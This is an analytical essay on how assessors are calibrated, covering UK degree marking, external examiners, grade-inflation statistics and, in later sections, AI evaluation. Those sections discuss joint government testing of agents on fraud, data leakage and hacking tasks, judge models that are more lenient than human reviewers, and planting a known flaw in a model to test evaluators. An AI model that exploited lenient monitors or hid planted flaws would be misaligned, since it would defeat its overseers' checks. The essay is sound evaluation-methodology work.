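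Sadler contrasts this with an Australian and New Zealand standard for safety glasses. A tester fires a steel ball about 6 mm wide into the lens at 45 metres per second. The lens fails if it cracks right through, if more than 5 mg of material comes off the far side, or if anything touches the eye of the dummy head. Any competent laboratory can repeat the test, because millimetres and milligrams mean the same everywhere. Essay quality has no such units, so adding detail to a marking grid will not make it that sort of standard.

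Sadler still thinks shared standards are possible. People are bad at holding an absolute level in their heads but fairly good at comparing two things side by side, so he would keep the standard in a set of examples, each with a piece of student work, its grade and an explanation of why it earned that grade. A word like "thorough" then refers to something the reader can see. Each grade would need several examples, since two very different essays can both deserve a first. He would begin with the line between pass and fail, then do the top grade, and leave experienced markers to work out the grades in between.

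QAA's predecessor had reached a similar view by 1997. Advance HE's *Calibration Standards* quotes its conclusion that assessors reach consistent decisions through contact with one another over time and by absorbing examples, and that no mark scheme can substitute for these. Academics had much of that contact informally when there were fewer universities and fewer people in each subject, but in a mass system somebody has to organise it.

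### Inside a calibration event

Advance HE, the sector body that took over the Higher Education Academy's work in 2018, tried to do so. It led the Degree Standards Project, a five-year programme that the OfS managed on behalf of England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most of the project was about training external examiners, but one strand tested ways to calibrate them. Its main format came from an Australian project in accounting called Achievement Matters, and it runs roughly like this:

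1. The organisers choose a standard to calibrate, such as the line between a lower and an upper second, and collect real student work that bears on it. They send this out in advance with the relevant reference documents, such as the subject benchmark statement.
2. Each participant judges every piece alone, using broad grades and not percentages.
3. Participants submit their judgements anonymously, and the facilitator puts the whole spread on a screen. Anonymity makes people less likely to mark defensively or to defer to someone senior.
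4. They discuss the work in small groups and then all together, and agree on the level each piece has reached.
5. They write down why it reached that level. The work, the agreed grade and the explanation together make an annotated exemplar, much as Sadler proposed, which people who weren't in the room can use.

Advance HE recommends at least 12 participants, ideally from several universities, and a facilitator who knows the subject. It found that asking each group to name the three characteristics that mattered most to a grade was a good way to find out what people really valued. In music, markers had to weigh technical against expressive playing. In chemistry, some gave more credit for communicating experimental findings and others for understanding the science. Two chemists could therefore agree that a student writes well but doesn't fully understand the reaction, and still grade the project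 a degree class apart.

The project also tried two other formats. In one, participants debated examples to write a short set of shared criteria. In the other, which was closer to external examining, three or four academics graded each piece of work without knowing its original mark or which university it came from. The department then learned whether outsiders confirmed its marking. Advance HE thought this gave departments much more powerful feedback than an external examiner does, but it took an enormous amount of preparation.

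Five subjects took part: geography, music, law, chemistry and veterinary education. The partners included the Royal Geographical Society, the Royal Society of Chemistry, the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, a group of conservatoires and a consortium of universities in north-west England. Advance HE has published case studies from music, geography and veterinary education.

The participants' first judgements varied in every subject. The project's report doesn't say by how much, but remarks that it is worrying to imagine what would happen if "the popular press got hold of" the range of marks. The differences were not generally related to the type of university. Markers from one mission group (an association of universities, such as the Russell Group) were not noticeably harsher than those from another, and markers from specialist institutions were neither stricter nor more lenient than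 those from ordinary departments in the same subject. The disagreement was between individuals, so recruiting examiners from more prestigious universities would not remove it.

The report also gives no figures for the spread after discussion. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because people asked to agree on a grade usually do. It matters more whether the same people would agree about new work a month later, back in their own departments. Advance HE said it was too early to know whether the events had made marking more consistent beyond the people who attended, or for how long, and that finding out would take a well-funded study over several years.

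The best before-and-after evidence comes from the Australian accountants. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by O'Connell and others in which two groups of markers graded the same three pieces of work twice. One group went through calibration between rounds, and the standard deviation of its marks and the gap between its highest and lowest marks both fell. This result is encouraging, but the groups were small, and the markers might have remembered what everyone had decided about the three pieces. New work in the second round would have been a much better test. Other studies that O'Donovan and colleagues review also found that calibration narrowed the differences between markers without removing them.

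Participants almost always like calibration events. *Degree Standards Project* (Bloxham, Rust and Reimann, 2019) reports that academics in the Australian and British trials, including earlier ones in law and hospitality, found them worthwhile "without exception". Most external examiners also think external examining works, so participants' enthusiasm is weak evidence that calibration does. It does suggest that reluctant participants were not the main obstacle.

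### Four thousand trained, five subjects calibrated

Advance HE reports that just over 4,000 academic staff have taken the project's general course for external examiners and that 48 institutions have adopted it. Advance HE also lists a calibration course but doesn't say how many people have taken it. Some runs of the general course included a calibration exercise, so the two courses overlap somewhat. Still, the general course operated on a larger scale than a set of trials in five subjects. When the project ended, its funders gave Advance HE a three-year licence to keep delivering the general course.

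The general course is much easier to offer widely. The same materials suit a historian and a chemist, and universities can train their own staff to teach it. So far, 94 people have completed that training. The course also works online. Advance HE's *The Degree Standards Project* reports that 796 people completed it in 2019-20, 344 of them in three online runs. That is about 115 people per online run, compared with about 20 for each of the other 22 courses.

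Calibration has to start again in each subject. Somebody must find suitable student work, recruit a dozen specialists from different universities, and turn their discussion into exemplars that others can use. The professional bodies and learned societies were keen but often had no staff to spare. The successful events depended on one committed and influential person, and Advance HE admitted that this was a poor basis for anything permanent. Participation was voluntary for universities and examiners, which it believed made the work "enormously difficult" to sustain.

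Universities also have less incentive to pay for calibration events than to send staff on the general course. A university that sends staff on the course gets trained examiners with certificates. If it pays for a calibration event, most of the benefit goes to other universities that teach the subject, and it may find that its own marks are out of line with theirs.

The general course does meet a need. In *Examining the Examiner*, Medland (2017) studied 36 external examiners' reports from three universities and interviewed some of the examiners. She had to approach 22 universities to find three that would share their reports. Her report gives the number of interviews as 20 in one place and 13 in another, but the study is small either way. All the interviewees said they had learned the job by doing it and by watching other examiners.

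Medland calls this a "broken apprenticeship model". In a working apprenticeship, the novice watches an expert, then practises with coaching and with help that the expert gradually withdraws. External examiners watch and practise, but they get very little feedback, and universities generally expect them to work independently from the start. What they learn depends on whom they happened to watch, and Medland found that practice differed in almost every respect, including sample size, how the board was run and how much contact the examiner had with staff.

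A course can fix part of this by telling every examiner the same things about the role. It can't do much for an examiner's sense of the standard if the other participants teach different subjects. One of Medland's interviewees said that examining had "opened my eyes to what I consider normal". She had learned something about her own standard by seeing someone else's. Calibration is designed to teach examiners in this way, and it gives them more than one department to compare.

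### The regulator's version

The OfS has since suggested another use for calibration. In November 2025, after investigating three universities' degree algorithms, it published guidance for universities planning algorithm changes that would produce more firsts or upper seconds. A university should be able to show that the new results reflect what its students know and can do. It can show this through a calibration exercise, which the Office for Students' *Bachelors' degree classification algorithms* (2025) specifies in an annex, or through another sufficiently robust review.

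The judges in this exercise decide whether a student's achievement across the whole degree justifies the class. The student discussed earlier, with averages of 57 and 62, gets a lower second if her two years count equally and an upper second if the final year counts double. If her university wanted to switch from the first rule to the second, the judges would consider her assessed work as a whole and decide whether she had reached the level of an upper second, using the national descriptions of each class and the course's own statements of what graduates should know.

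The OfS wants a university's sample to include, for each class of degree, borderline students just above and just below the boundary, as well as typical students who sit clearly inside the class. The sample should also cover every algorithm the university uses to classify bachelor's degrees and the broad types of subject it teaches.

No judge can be a member of the university's staff. Current external examiners may take part, but the university should not rely on them alone and should include people from several types of institution. The OfS is unlikely to consider former external examiners appropriate, because it wants a fresh view. It will give more weight to an exercise that includes judges who have never examined for the university.

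This is a stricter test than ordinary external examining, and a more relevant one if the worry is about degree classes. But it is calibration in a different sense from Sadler's, because the OfS wants to check a university's awards against the judges and doesn't mention checking the judges against one another. The annex sets no minimum number of judges, and does not require them to decide on a class before they learn what the algorithm produced or to report how often they disagreed. Given the results of the grid study, two panels of experienced academics might well reach different conclusions about the new algorithm from the same records. A university could address this with little effort by having the panel judge a few practice records first, in the way Advance HE describes, and publishing the spread of its judgements along with the verdict.

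### Can experienced assessors change?

Much of the case against calibration comes from medicine, where examiners judge skills that no checklist fully captures. *Examiner training* (Crossley, Groves et al., 2019) cites trials in which training had little or no effect on assessors' reliability, even when it drew on good theory. Showing assessors how their marks compare with other people's has had mixed results. In one study of school examinations, only some examiners became more consistent. In a test of spoken English, examiners valued the feedback but went on marking as before.

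In a study of written English tests, feedback brought the markers closer together, but the marks became less reliable overall because the markers also distinguished less between strong and weak candidates. Reliability here means the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between candidates. Markers who gave everyone 60 would agree perfectly but wouldn't distinguish between candidates at all. Suppose candidates' true marks have a standard deviation of 8 and the markers' errors have one of 5. Reliability is then 64/(64 + 25), or 0.72. If feedback cuts the errors to 4 but also narrows the spread between candidates to 5, reliability falls to 25/(25 + 16), or 0.61.

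Crossley and colleagues give three explanations for why assessors differ, taken from a 2014 review by Gingerich and others. Assessors may be applying the criteria wrongly, in which case training should help. They may be fallible, because people are poor at this kind of judgement. Or they may be "meaningfully different", with each expert noticing something real that the others miss. For example, one surgeon might notice that a trainee hesitates over the anatomy while another notices how well she reassures the patient, and making their marks agree would lose information.

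To find out what examiners do with feedback, Crossley and colleagues showed 17 experienced examiners charts comparing their marks with other examiners' and asked them to think aloud. The examiners all worked on an exam that surgeons in the UK and Ireland must pass before advanced training. Most welcomed the idea of feedback, but many then misread the charts, doubted that the charts applied to them, or focused on whichever result matched what they already believed. One said it was "above my pay station". Those who did decide to change interpreted the feedback through their existing principles instead of adopting the group's standard. The problem was partly the design of the charts, since a low average could mean either a harsh examiner or a difficult part of the exam.

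The researchers reply to the pessimists that assessors are trainable, fallible and meaningfully different. They recommend face-to-face training in which examiners can challenge what they are told and examine how they reach their judgements. That sounds much like a calibration event, so the failures they describe are stronger evidence against charts and lectures than against calibration. But those failures don't show that calibration works, and the Australian experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

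O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some disagreement is legitimate. They think calibration events should record where people still differ and why, because consensus can give false assurance. Staff on casual contracts tend to defer to people who may influence whether they are rehired, so they can appear to agree when their judgements still differ. The article's doubts carry some weight because Nicola Reimann co-wrote both it and Advance HE's much more hopeful report.

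A university still has to award each student a single degree class. If two markers differ because they interpret "critical" differently, discussion ought to resolve it. If they understand each other and still differ, it is better to use more markers and average their marks, which keeps both views. Neither remedy helps if all the markers are too generous. A group that calibrates only with itself can agree closely on a standard that another group would reject, as Sadler also warned, so it needs an external check.

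### Joint tests by government institutes

AI evaluators have begun to compare methods too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government AI institutes, set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and they have published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. The second exercise, in February 2025, included a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led that work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

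The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, meaning models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands.

Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English and Telugu, using about 1,200 simulated tools. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then reviewed those judgements in their own languages. The report refers to the models by letter rather than by name. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, six countries translated the material and annotated the results, and France and Korea tried different settings.

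The two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were more lenient. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report on the exercise, the reviewers could see the judge models' verdicts when they made their own. The true rates of disagreement may therefore be higher. External examiners likewise see a script's mark before they judge it.

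In the second strand, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. They started from common settings, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. The teams then varied different settings, including the instructions, tools, number of attempts, token limit and "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. One model got worse as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference to either. Faults in the simulated computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so some of those failures may be due more to the test than to the model.

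This work is useful, and it meets the first requirement of calibration, since several teams tested the same models on the same tasks. But the teams deliberately varied the settings to learn which ones matter. UK AISI's account describes how scores changed with the settings. It does not report how much the teams' results differed under the same settings, which an examiner would want to know first.

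The network doesn't seem to have published a fourth exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) looked for one and found none, and notes that the US did not take part in the third. Two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, have continued on a smaller scale. They tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) brings together the scenarios, tools and scoring criteria that each institute had developed.

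The network has also turned to written guidance. It finished its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, and later guidance will pay particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), sensibly advises evaluators comparing models to always score the outputs in the same way. Whether they should also produce the outputs in the same way depends on the purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Guidance this detailed will prevent many mistakes, but Sadler's objection still applies to parts of it. For instance, it tells evaluators to investigate "substantial discrepancies"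 and leaves them to decide what is substantial.

### Checking the laboratories

Laboratories that test blood or drinking water have a routine way of deciding what counts as substantial. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, which measure them in their usual way without knowing the right answer. The organiser then gives each laboratory a score:

z = (result − reference) / σ

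The reference is the best available value for the sample, and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable for this kind of measurement. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and beyond 3 the laboratory must find out what went wrong.

Suppose several AI evaluators run the same model on the same hacking tasks. The reference success rate is 42%, σ is 5 percentage points, and one evaluator reports 55%. Its z is (55 − 42)/5, or 2.6, which counts as a warning. If results follow a normal distribution around the reference, a result at least this far from it in either direction would occur by chance about once in a hundred times.

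Whether a result is investigated depends heavily on the choice of σ. With a σ of 10 points, the same result gets a z of 1.3 and nobody looks into it. On a set of 100 tasks with one attempt at each, luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points, so a σ much smaller than that would penalise evaluators for bad luck. Ten attempts at each task would reduce this to at most about 1.6 points, and the organiser could then use a smaller σ.

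The warning alone doesn't explain why the evaluator's score was high. The evaluator may have counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, or left the agent with internet access, so that it could look up the answers. It may also have built a better scaffold. Epoch AI found differences of 11 and 15 points between scaffolds, which with a σ of 5 would give competent work a z of 2.2 or 3.0. A water laboratory that finds more lead than the sample contains has made a mistake, but an AI evaluator that gets more out of a model than everyone else may be the only one that has measured it properly. When testing whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator reporting 29%, with a z of −2.6, is usually more worrying than one reporting a high score.

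It would therefore make sense to test evaluators in separate rounds. In one, they would all use the same scaffold and settings, so a large z in either direction would point to an error. In another, they would all score the same stored transcripts, which is the nearest thing in AI to a calibration event. The reference scores would come from people who had judged the transcripts without seeing anyone else's verdict. Skill at elicitation needs its own round, in which evaluators use whatever methods they like and are measured against the highest legitimate score rather than by z.

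Any of these rounds needs a reference, and there are three obvious places to get one.

The organiser of a calibration exercise could create a test case with a known answer. Water laboratories, for example, sometimes receive clean water with a known amount of lead added. A developer could likewise train a known flaw into a model, such as a tendency to reveal passwords in certain situations, and see which evaluators find it. The right answer would be beyond dispute, but a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

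The developer's published score is the most convenient reference for grading outside evaluators, but using it would be circular. The evaluators are there to check the developer, and they would soon learn to pass by matching its number. The score is still useful for detecting when an evaluator is unknowingly using a faulty copy of the model, and the network's guidance recommends comparing early results with it, or with other published scores, for this purpose.

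That leaves the evaluators' own consensus, usually the median of their results. This works well with dozens of laboratories, but only three teams ran the hacking tests in the 2025 exercise. If they had reported 40%, 42% and 55%, the median would have been 42%, and the team that reported 55% would have received the warning. But if the other two had used the same weak scaffold, the warning would have gone to the wrong team.

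The reference is hard to keep unchanged. An organiser can divide a water sample into a hundred bottles and store some of them, but a model that evaluators reach over the internet may change when the developer updates it. Different companies can also serve the same model with different limits or in a compressed form, and its answers vary a little even at temperature zero. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, solves most of this because every evaluator can keep an identical copy. Its success rate can still rise as people build better tools for it, so 42% would have to be recorded as the result for that model with a particular scaffold, set of tasks and budget. An evaluator that reproduces the reference result on an old open model has shown that it can run a test correctly, but it could still miss what a new model can do.

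## Grade inflation: how a shared standard can drift

The share of graduates from English universities who got a first more than doubled in the ten years to 2020-21, while external examiners were checking the marks. Better calibration might not have prevented this, because assessors who agree closely can all become more generous at the same pace without any of them looking out of line.

### What counts as inflation

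A rise in the share of students who get high grades is grade inflation only if the students' work has not improved to match. *Degree classification*, a 2018 report for UKSCQA, the standing committee that later published the *External Examining Principles*, takes its definition from the American authors Rosovsky and Hartley, who describe inflation as a long upward shift in grades "without a corresponding increase in student achievement".

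Unexplained attainment is the part of a rise in grades that the English regulator's model can't attribute to changes in who the students are and what they study. Suppose a university gives firsts to 16 of every 100 graduates, and some years later to 29. If the later students arrived with better school results, and the model therefore predicts 18 firsts, the other 11 are unexplained. Perhaps 6 of those 11 are due to better teaching and 5 to softer marking. Only the 5 are inflation, but no model of this kind can separate them from the 6.

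### The English figures

The Office for Students' *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026) covers full-time UK students at 142 English universities and colleges. Firsts rose from 15.8% of classified degrees in 2010-11 to 37.7% in 2020-21, then fell in each of the next three years, to 28.8% in 2023-24. Over the same period, the combined share of firsts and upper seconds rose from 67.5% to 84.5%, then fell to 77.2%.

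The OfS uses its model to estimate what these shares would have been if universities had gone on awarding degrees as they did in 2010-11. The model includes each graduate's university, subject, age and entry qualifications. In effect, the OfS works out how often a student with given A-levels (the main school-leaving exams in England) got a first in a given subject in 2010-11, and applies the same odds to similar students who graduated later. For firsts and upper seconds together, the model predicts 67.4% in 2023-24, so the unexplained part is:

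77.2 − 67.4 = 9.8 percentage points

For firsts alone, the unexplained share of graduates is 28.8% − 17.7%, or 11.1 percentage points. The report's summary gives 11.4, but its table and main text both support 11.1. So does the Office for Students' press release, *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year*, which describes nearly 40% of firsts as unexplained (11.1 divided by 28.8). About 11 in 100 graduates have a first that the model doesn't predict.

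| Year | Firsts: actual | Firsts: modelled | Firsts: unexplained | Firsts and 2:1s: actual | Firsts and 2:1s: modelled | Firsts and 2:1s: unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010-11 | 15.8% | 15.9% | −0.1 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0.0 |
| 2018-19 | 29.4% | 16.0% | 13.4 | 79.0% | 66.6% | 12.5 |
| 2020-21 | 37.7% | 15.8% | 21.9 | 84.5% | 65.9% | 18.6 |
| 2021-22 | 33.3% | 15.5% | 17.7 | 80.7% | 65.1% | 15.6 |
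| 2023-24 | 28.8% | 17.7% | 11.1 | 77.2% | 67.4% | 9.8 |

Some rows are a tenth of a point out because of rounding.

Figures for the whole UK extend a year further, to 2024/25. *Subject to change*, a report by Pflanz that the Higher Education Policy Institute published in November 2026, puts firsts at 27.8% that year, up from 20.6% ten years earlier. Firsts and upper seconds together rose from 67.0% to 73.4%. Croft (2026), in *New statistics for 2024/25 academic year show overall decrease in student numbers*, quotes the Higher Education Statistics Agency as saying that 30% of that year's first degrees were firsts, one percentage point more than the year before. The two figures for firsts probably differ because one includes unclassified degrees in the total. If the agency's figure is right, the post-pandemic fall in firsts has stopped, at least for the UK as a whole.

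### What else could explain the rise

The OfS acknowledges that better teaching could account for some of the rise in grades that it calls unexplained. Universities UK, which represents the universities, lists better teaching, students' hard work and employers' expectations among the causes. These are reasonable suggestions. A student who pays high fees and expects employers to reject anyone with a lower second has good reason to work harder than earlier students did.

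The pandemic explains part of the pattern. In 2020, many universities brought in "safety net" or no-detriment rules so that disruption would not pull students' results down. The share of firsts rose by 6.4 percentage points in a single year, much too fast for better teaching to explain. According to Wonkhe, many universities dropped the explicit rules under pressure from regulators when in-person teaching returned, and the share of top degrees fell. But the pandemic can't explain the earlier rise. By 2018-19, the unexplained share of firsts had already reached 13.4 percentage points, more than in 2023-24.

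Kernohan, writing on the same site, thinks the model is too simple to justify the suspicion raised by the word "unexplained". The OfS removed sex, ethnicity, disability and neighbourhood from the model in 2023, and it also leaves out auditions and portfolios. Goldsmiths, an arts-focused university in London that selects many students by portfolio, ranks highest for unexplained firsts and upper seconds. East London and Bradford come next, although they take many students from under-represented groups and award far fewer top degrees than Durham or Bath. The OfS had also withdrawn the standard errors from its annex after problems calculating them, so readers could not judge how precise the estimates were.

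The missing error estimates matter most to accusations of grade inflation against a particular university. The missing variables are a weaker objection to the national trend, because an omitted variable can explain a rise only if it has changed. If Goldsmiths has always chosen gifted artists with modest A-levels, its students should have done better than predicted in 2010-11 too. The OfS also compares each university with itself in 2010-11, which removes any such constant advantage.

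Entry grades are a bigger problem, because they changed too. Teachers set A-level grades during the pandemic, and the first students with those grades graduated in 2022-23. Between 2021-22 and 2023-24, the share of firsts predicted by the model rose from 15.5% to 17.7%. If teachers' grades were more generous than exam grades, they overstated the later students' ability, and the model predicted too many firsts for them. Unexplained firsts fell by 6.6 percentage points over those two years, and about a third of that fall came from the higher prediction. Universities may therefore have corrected their marking by less than the 6.6-point fall suggests.

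Bachan (2018), in *The drivers of degree classifications*, used a richer model for 128 UK universities over the decade to 2016/17. As well as entry scores, it includes student-staff ratios and spending on facilities and academic services, and it allows for some universities being more efficient than others at turning these into good degrees. Bachan still found unexplained increases from 2010/11 onwards, relative to 2007/08, and they were larger for firsts than for firsts and upper seconds together. An earlier study with similar methods, Johnes and Soo (2015), in *Grades across universities over time*, found no inflation at the boundary between upper and lower seconds from 2004 to 2012. The study periods help reconcile the two results. Johnes and Soo's data stop in 2012, soon after Bachan's unexplained increases begin, and the OfS also dates the faster growth in firsts from 2010/11.

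In Bachan's sample, top degrees rose from 58.8% of all results in 2011 to 65.9% in 2014. Many people attribute softer marking to universities competing harder for students after 2012, when fees in England rose to £9,000. But the first students to pay those fees on a three-year course graduated in 2015, so their demands for better grades can't have started the rise, although universities may have begun competing before fees rose.

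The OfS report's figures for students with low A-level grades are hard to explain by better teaching alone. Among students who arrived with three Ds, the share getting a first rose from 6.7% in 2010-11 to 23.9% in 2023-24. By then these students, the weakest entrants listed, were getting firsts more often than the average student had 13 years earlier. Among students with three As or better, the share rose from about 34% to 45%. Good teaching might well help weaker entrants most, but it would have to have helped them a great deal to explain a rise this large.

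### Coursework and exams

Pflanz's figures by subject suggest one likely cause. Over the ten years to 2025, the share of firsts and upper seconds rose by more than 10 points in applied sciences, creative arts and computing, but by less than 3 points in the most quantitative sciences, and it fell in medical sciences. *Report exposes the university subjects students are getting more firsts in* (Cox, 2026) lists the largest rises in firsts alone from the same report, including 13.2 points in performing arts and 12.4 in computing.

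The subjects with small rises have mostly kept traditional exams. In the Russell Group, a set of large research universities, in-person exams typically count for at least 90% of the mark in core mathematics and physics modules. Pflanz cites studies in which switching from exams to coursework raised marks without any change in the students' ability or the teaching.

This kind of inflation can happen even when every mark is right. A student who has three weeks and a library usually writes a better essay than she could in an hour. Her department may be right to give the coursework 70 and the exam answer 62. An external examiner who reads the coursework will agree with the 70, because it is a first-class essay. But if the department replaces half its exams with coursework, more students of the same ability will graduate with firsts.

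Differences in assessment don't prove that all the variation between subjects is inflation. Firsts tended to increase most in subjects that started with few, so some of the variation may be a correction. A performing arts department that gave far fewer firsts than the history department, for example, might have been too strict. Pflanz accepts that attainment and teaching may have improved more in some subjects, but doubts that this explains the whole pattern.

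The evidence makes some grade inflation likely but doesn't show how much. A general improvement in teaching and a general softening of marking produce the same rise in grades, and only a review of the students' work could distinguish them.

### Half a mark a year

External examiners compare students' work with work from other universities in the same year. That comparison can't detect a change that all the universities share.

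If every university starts with the same standard for a first, and each year sets its standard half a mark below its peers' average from the year before, that average will fall by half a mark a year. After ten years, work that would once have earned 65 will earn 70. The universities will still share the same standard, so an examiner from one will find the marking at another exactly right.

The same thing happens if the universities begin with different standards. Suppose each one moves halfway towards the average every year and then lowers its standard by half a mark. The average still falls by half a mark a year, because the moves towards it cancel out. The differences between universities halve each year, so two that started four marks apart will be less than a tenth of a mark apart after six years. Anyone who compared the universities with each other would see standards becoming more consistent.

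Real universities have shown a similar pattern. UKSCQA found that between 2010-11 and 2016-17 the average share of firsts and upper seconds rose by 11 percentage points across 125 institutions, while the spread among the middle half of institutions narrowed. The Office for Students could see the shared rise because it compared every university with a fixed 2010-11 baseline. By 2020-21 almost the whole distribution had shifted upwards.

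The yearly step could be smaller than half a mark. If students' final averages in 2010-11 followed a normal distribution, the published shares of firsts and upper seconds imply a mean of about 63 and a standard deviation of about 7. Raising everyone's average by 2 marks would produce the 2023-24 share of firsts and upper seconds combined, and raising it by 3 would produce the share of firsts alone. Spread over 13 years, the whole increase, including any part that students earned, comes to about a fifth of a mark a year. An examiner with 20 scripts could hardly detect a rise of 2 marks, let alone the rise in a single year.

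Universities also have reasons to let their standards fall slightly below the average. Bachan's review of the literature includes the argument that academic standards are a public good. All universities benefit if employers trust a first, but a university that marks a little generously keeps nearly all of that benefit and pleases its own students. When fees are fixed and there are places to fill, generous marking can also attract students as a discount would. UKSCQA describes a ratchet in which real improvements in attainment raise the share of top degrees at some universities and so increase the pressure on others to raise theirs.

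Kernohan doubts that any university inflates grades as a matter of policy, and notes that the regulator's three investigations found no current inflation. He may be right on both counts, but the average could still drift without anyone intending it.

### What part examiners played

There is little direct evidence that external examiners pushed grades up, but they could have. Suppose two departments' marks differ by 2 for the same work, and the departments exchange advice through their examiners. If the strict department hears that its students are losing out and raises its marks by 2, while the generous one changes nothing, the gap closes and the average rises by 1 mark. Departments probably find it easier to act on advice to mark more generously. But nobody seems to have counted how often examiners recommend higher marks and how often lower ones, so this remains a guess about how drift might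 spread.

External examiners, as a body, do not seem to have raised the alarm. Most respondents to the Higher Education Academy's survey for its 2015 review trusted the system, although the share of firsts in England had risen from 15.8% to 23.2% in the four years to 2014-15. Some examiners may have thought students had earned the rise. Others may not have noticed it, because they were relying on memory and a shift of a fifth of a mark a year is hard to notice.

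Some of the rise was also outside examiners' control. Advance HE points out that examiners have no say over how the university's degree algorithm uses marks, and concludes that external examining alone cannot offset the danger of inflation. Even before that stage, an examiner usually has to choose between changing the marks for a whole module and changing nothing. A contributor to Times Higher Education writes that examiners mostly change nothing. That is sensible when the marks are a point too high, but when examiners in every department do the same, slightly lenient marking persists everywhere.

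Universities UK and Pflanz both want to strengthen external examining in response to grade inflation. More training and more careful sampling of this year's scripts would improve comparisons between departments, but would do nothing about a drift that the departments share. An examiner who sees ten years of results can at least ask why they rose. QAA (2026) reports that one institution has created a chief external examiner who will contribute to its annual analysis of degree classifications.

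### When competitors set the standard

AI developers have few shared standards to drift from. Several have instead published their own policies, which name capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities require. Some of these policies now refer to what other developers do.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

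Those conditions restrain developers, but they don't prevent standards from drifting together. Suppose every leading developer's safeguards let through 1 harmful request in 100, and then one developer releases a model that lets through 3. The others can argue that a malicious user will choose that model, so relaxing their own safeguards to 2 in 100 adds little risk and still leaves them more protective than their rival. If another company later goes to 5, the rest can go to 4. Each step satisfies a comparison with the least careful developer, but the rest now let through four times as many harmful requests per 100 as they did at the start.

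Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model reached the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios the company listed, so its rating depended partly on what was already available. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But once the first such model is released, every later one is compared with it, so one developer's mistake can become the baseline for the others.

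From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. According to TIME, the company also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

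Anthropic's first reason was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, that the science of testing had turned out to be too weak to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the strongest security measures in the old policy might be impossible for any single company to carry out.

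The argument about pausing is a serious one, since a pause by one company may do little for safety if its rivals carry on. But if Anthropic promises to match its competitors and they all relax their efforts, it can relax too and still keep its promise. An outside evaluator who checks only whether a developer followed its current policy, or did at least as well as its rivals, would find no problem.

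The companies announced these changes, and anyone can compare two versions of a policy. Grade inflation is harder to detect, because a lecturer whose standard slips by a fifth of a mark leaves no record of the change and probably doesn't notice it.

### Tests that models outgrow

A safety standard can also weaken because the test becomes too easy. Cybench, one of the two sets of hacking tasks in the government institutes' 2025 exercise, still separated stronger models from weaker ones that summer. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve almost all of it, and that the company's cyber tests were no longer useful for tracking progress. Scores had also reached the ceiling on most of its automated tests of whether a model could do AI research. Anthropic based its conclusion that the model could not replace a junior researcher largely on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

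A degree class can reach a ceiling too. An employer can use a first to find strong candidates when 16 graduates in 100 have one. When 38 do, a first is much less useful for this, and the employer starts to rely on interviews or the name of the university. Anthropic's survey similarly replaced a common measure with personal judgement. Its staff know the model well, but their idea of what a junior researcher does may change as they hand more of the work to the model.

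In the same month, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems discussed earlier. It had audited 138 of the tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in about 59% of them. It also found signs that leading models had seen some of the solutions during training. A model may therefore score high because it remembers solutions, or low because of faults that no model could get past.

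Developers are right to replace worn-out tests, but the standard can shift each time they do. Someone has to decide which score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold. If the developer sets the new threshold just above what its current model can do, the model will stay below it and pass, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the threshold is higher than before.

### Something that stays still

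Peer comparison needs a fixed anchor, something from the past that assessors can judge again. For universities, the obvious anchor is old work. A department with the kind of archive the Dearing report recommended could, with little effort, mix scripts from ten years ago, with their marks removed, into a batch its lecturers are marking now. If the old scripts averaged 62 then and average 65 today, marking has probably become 3 marks more lenient.

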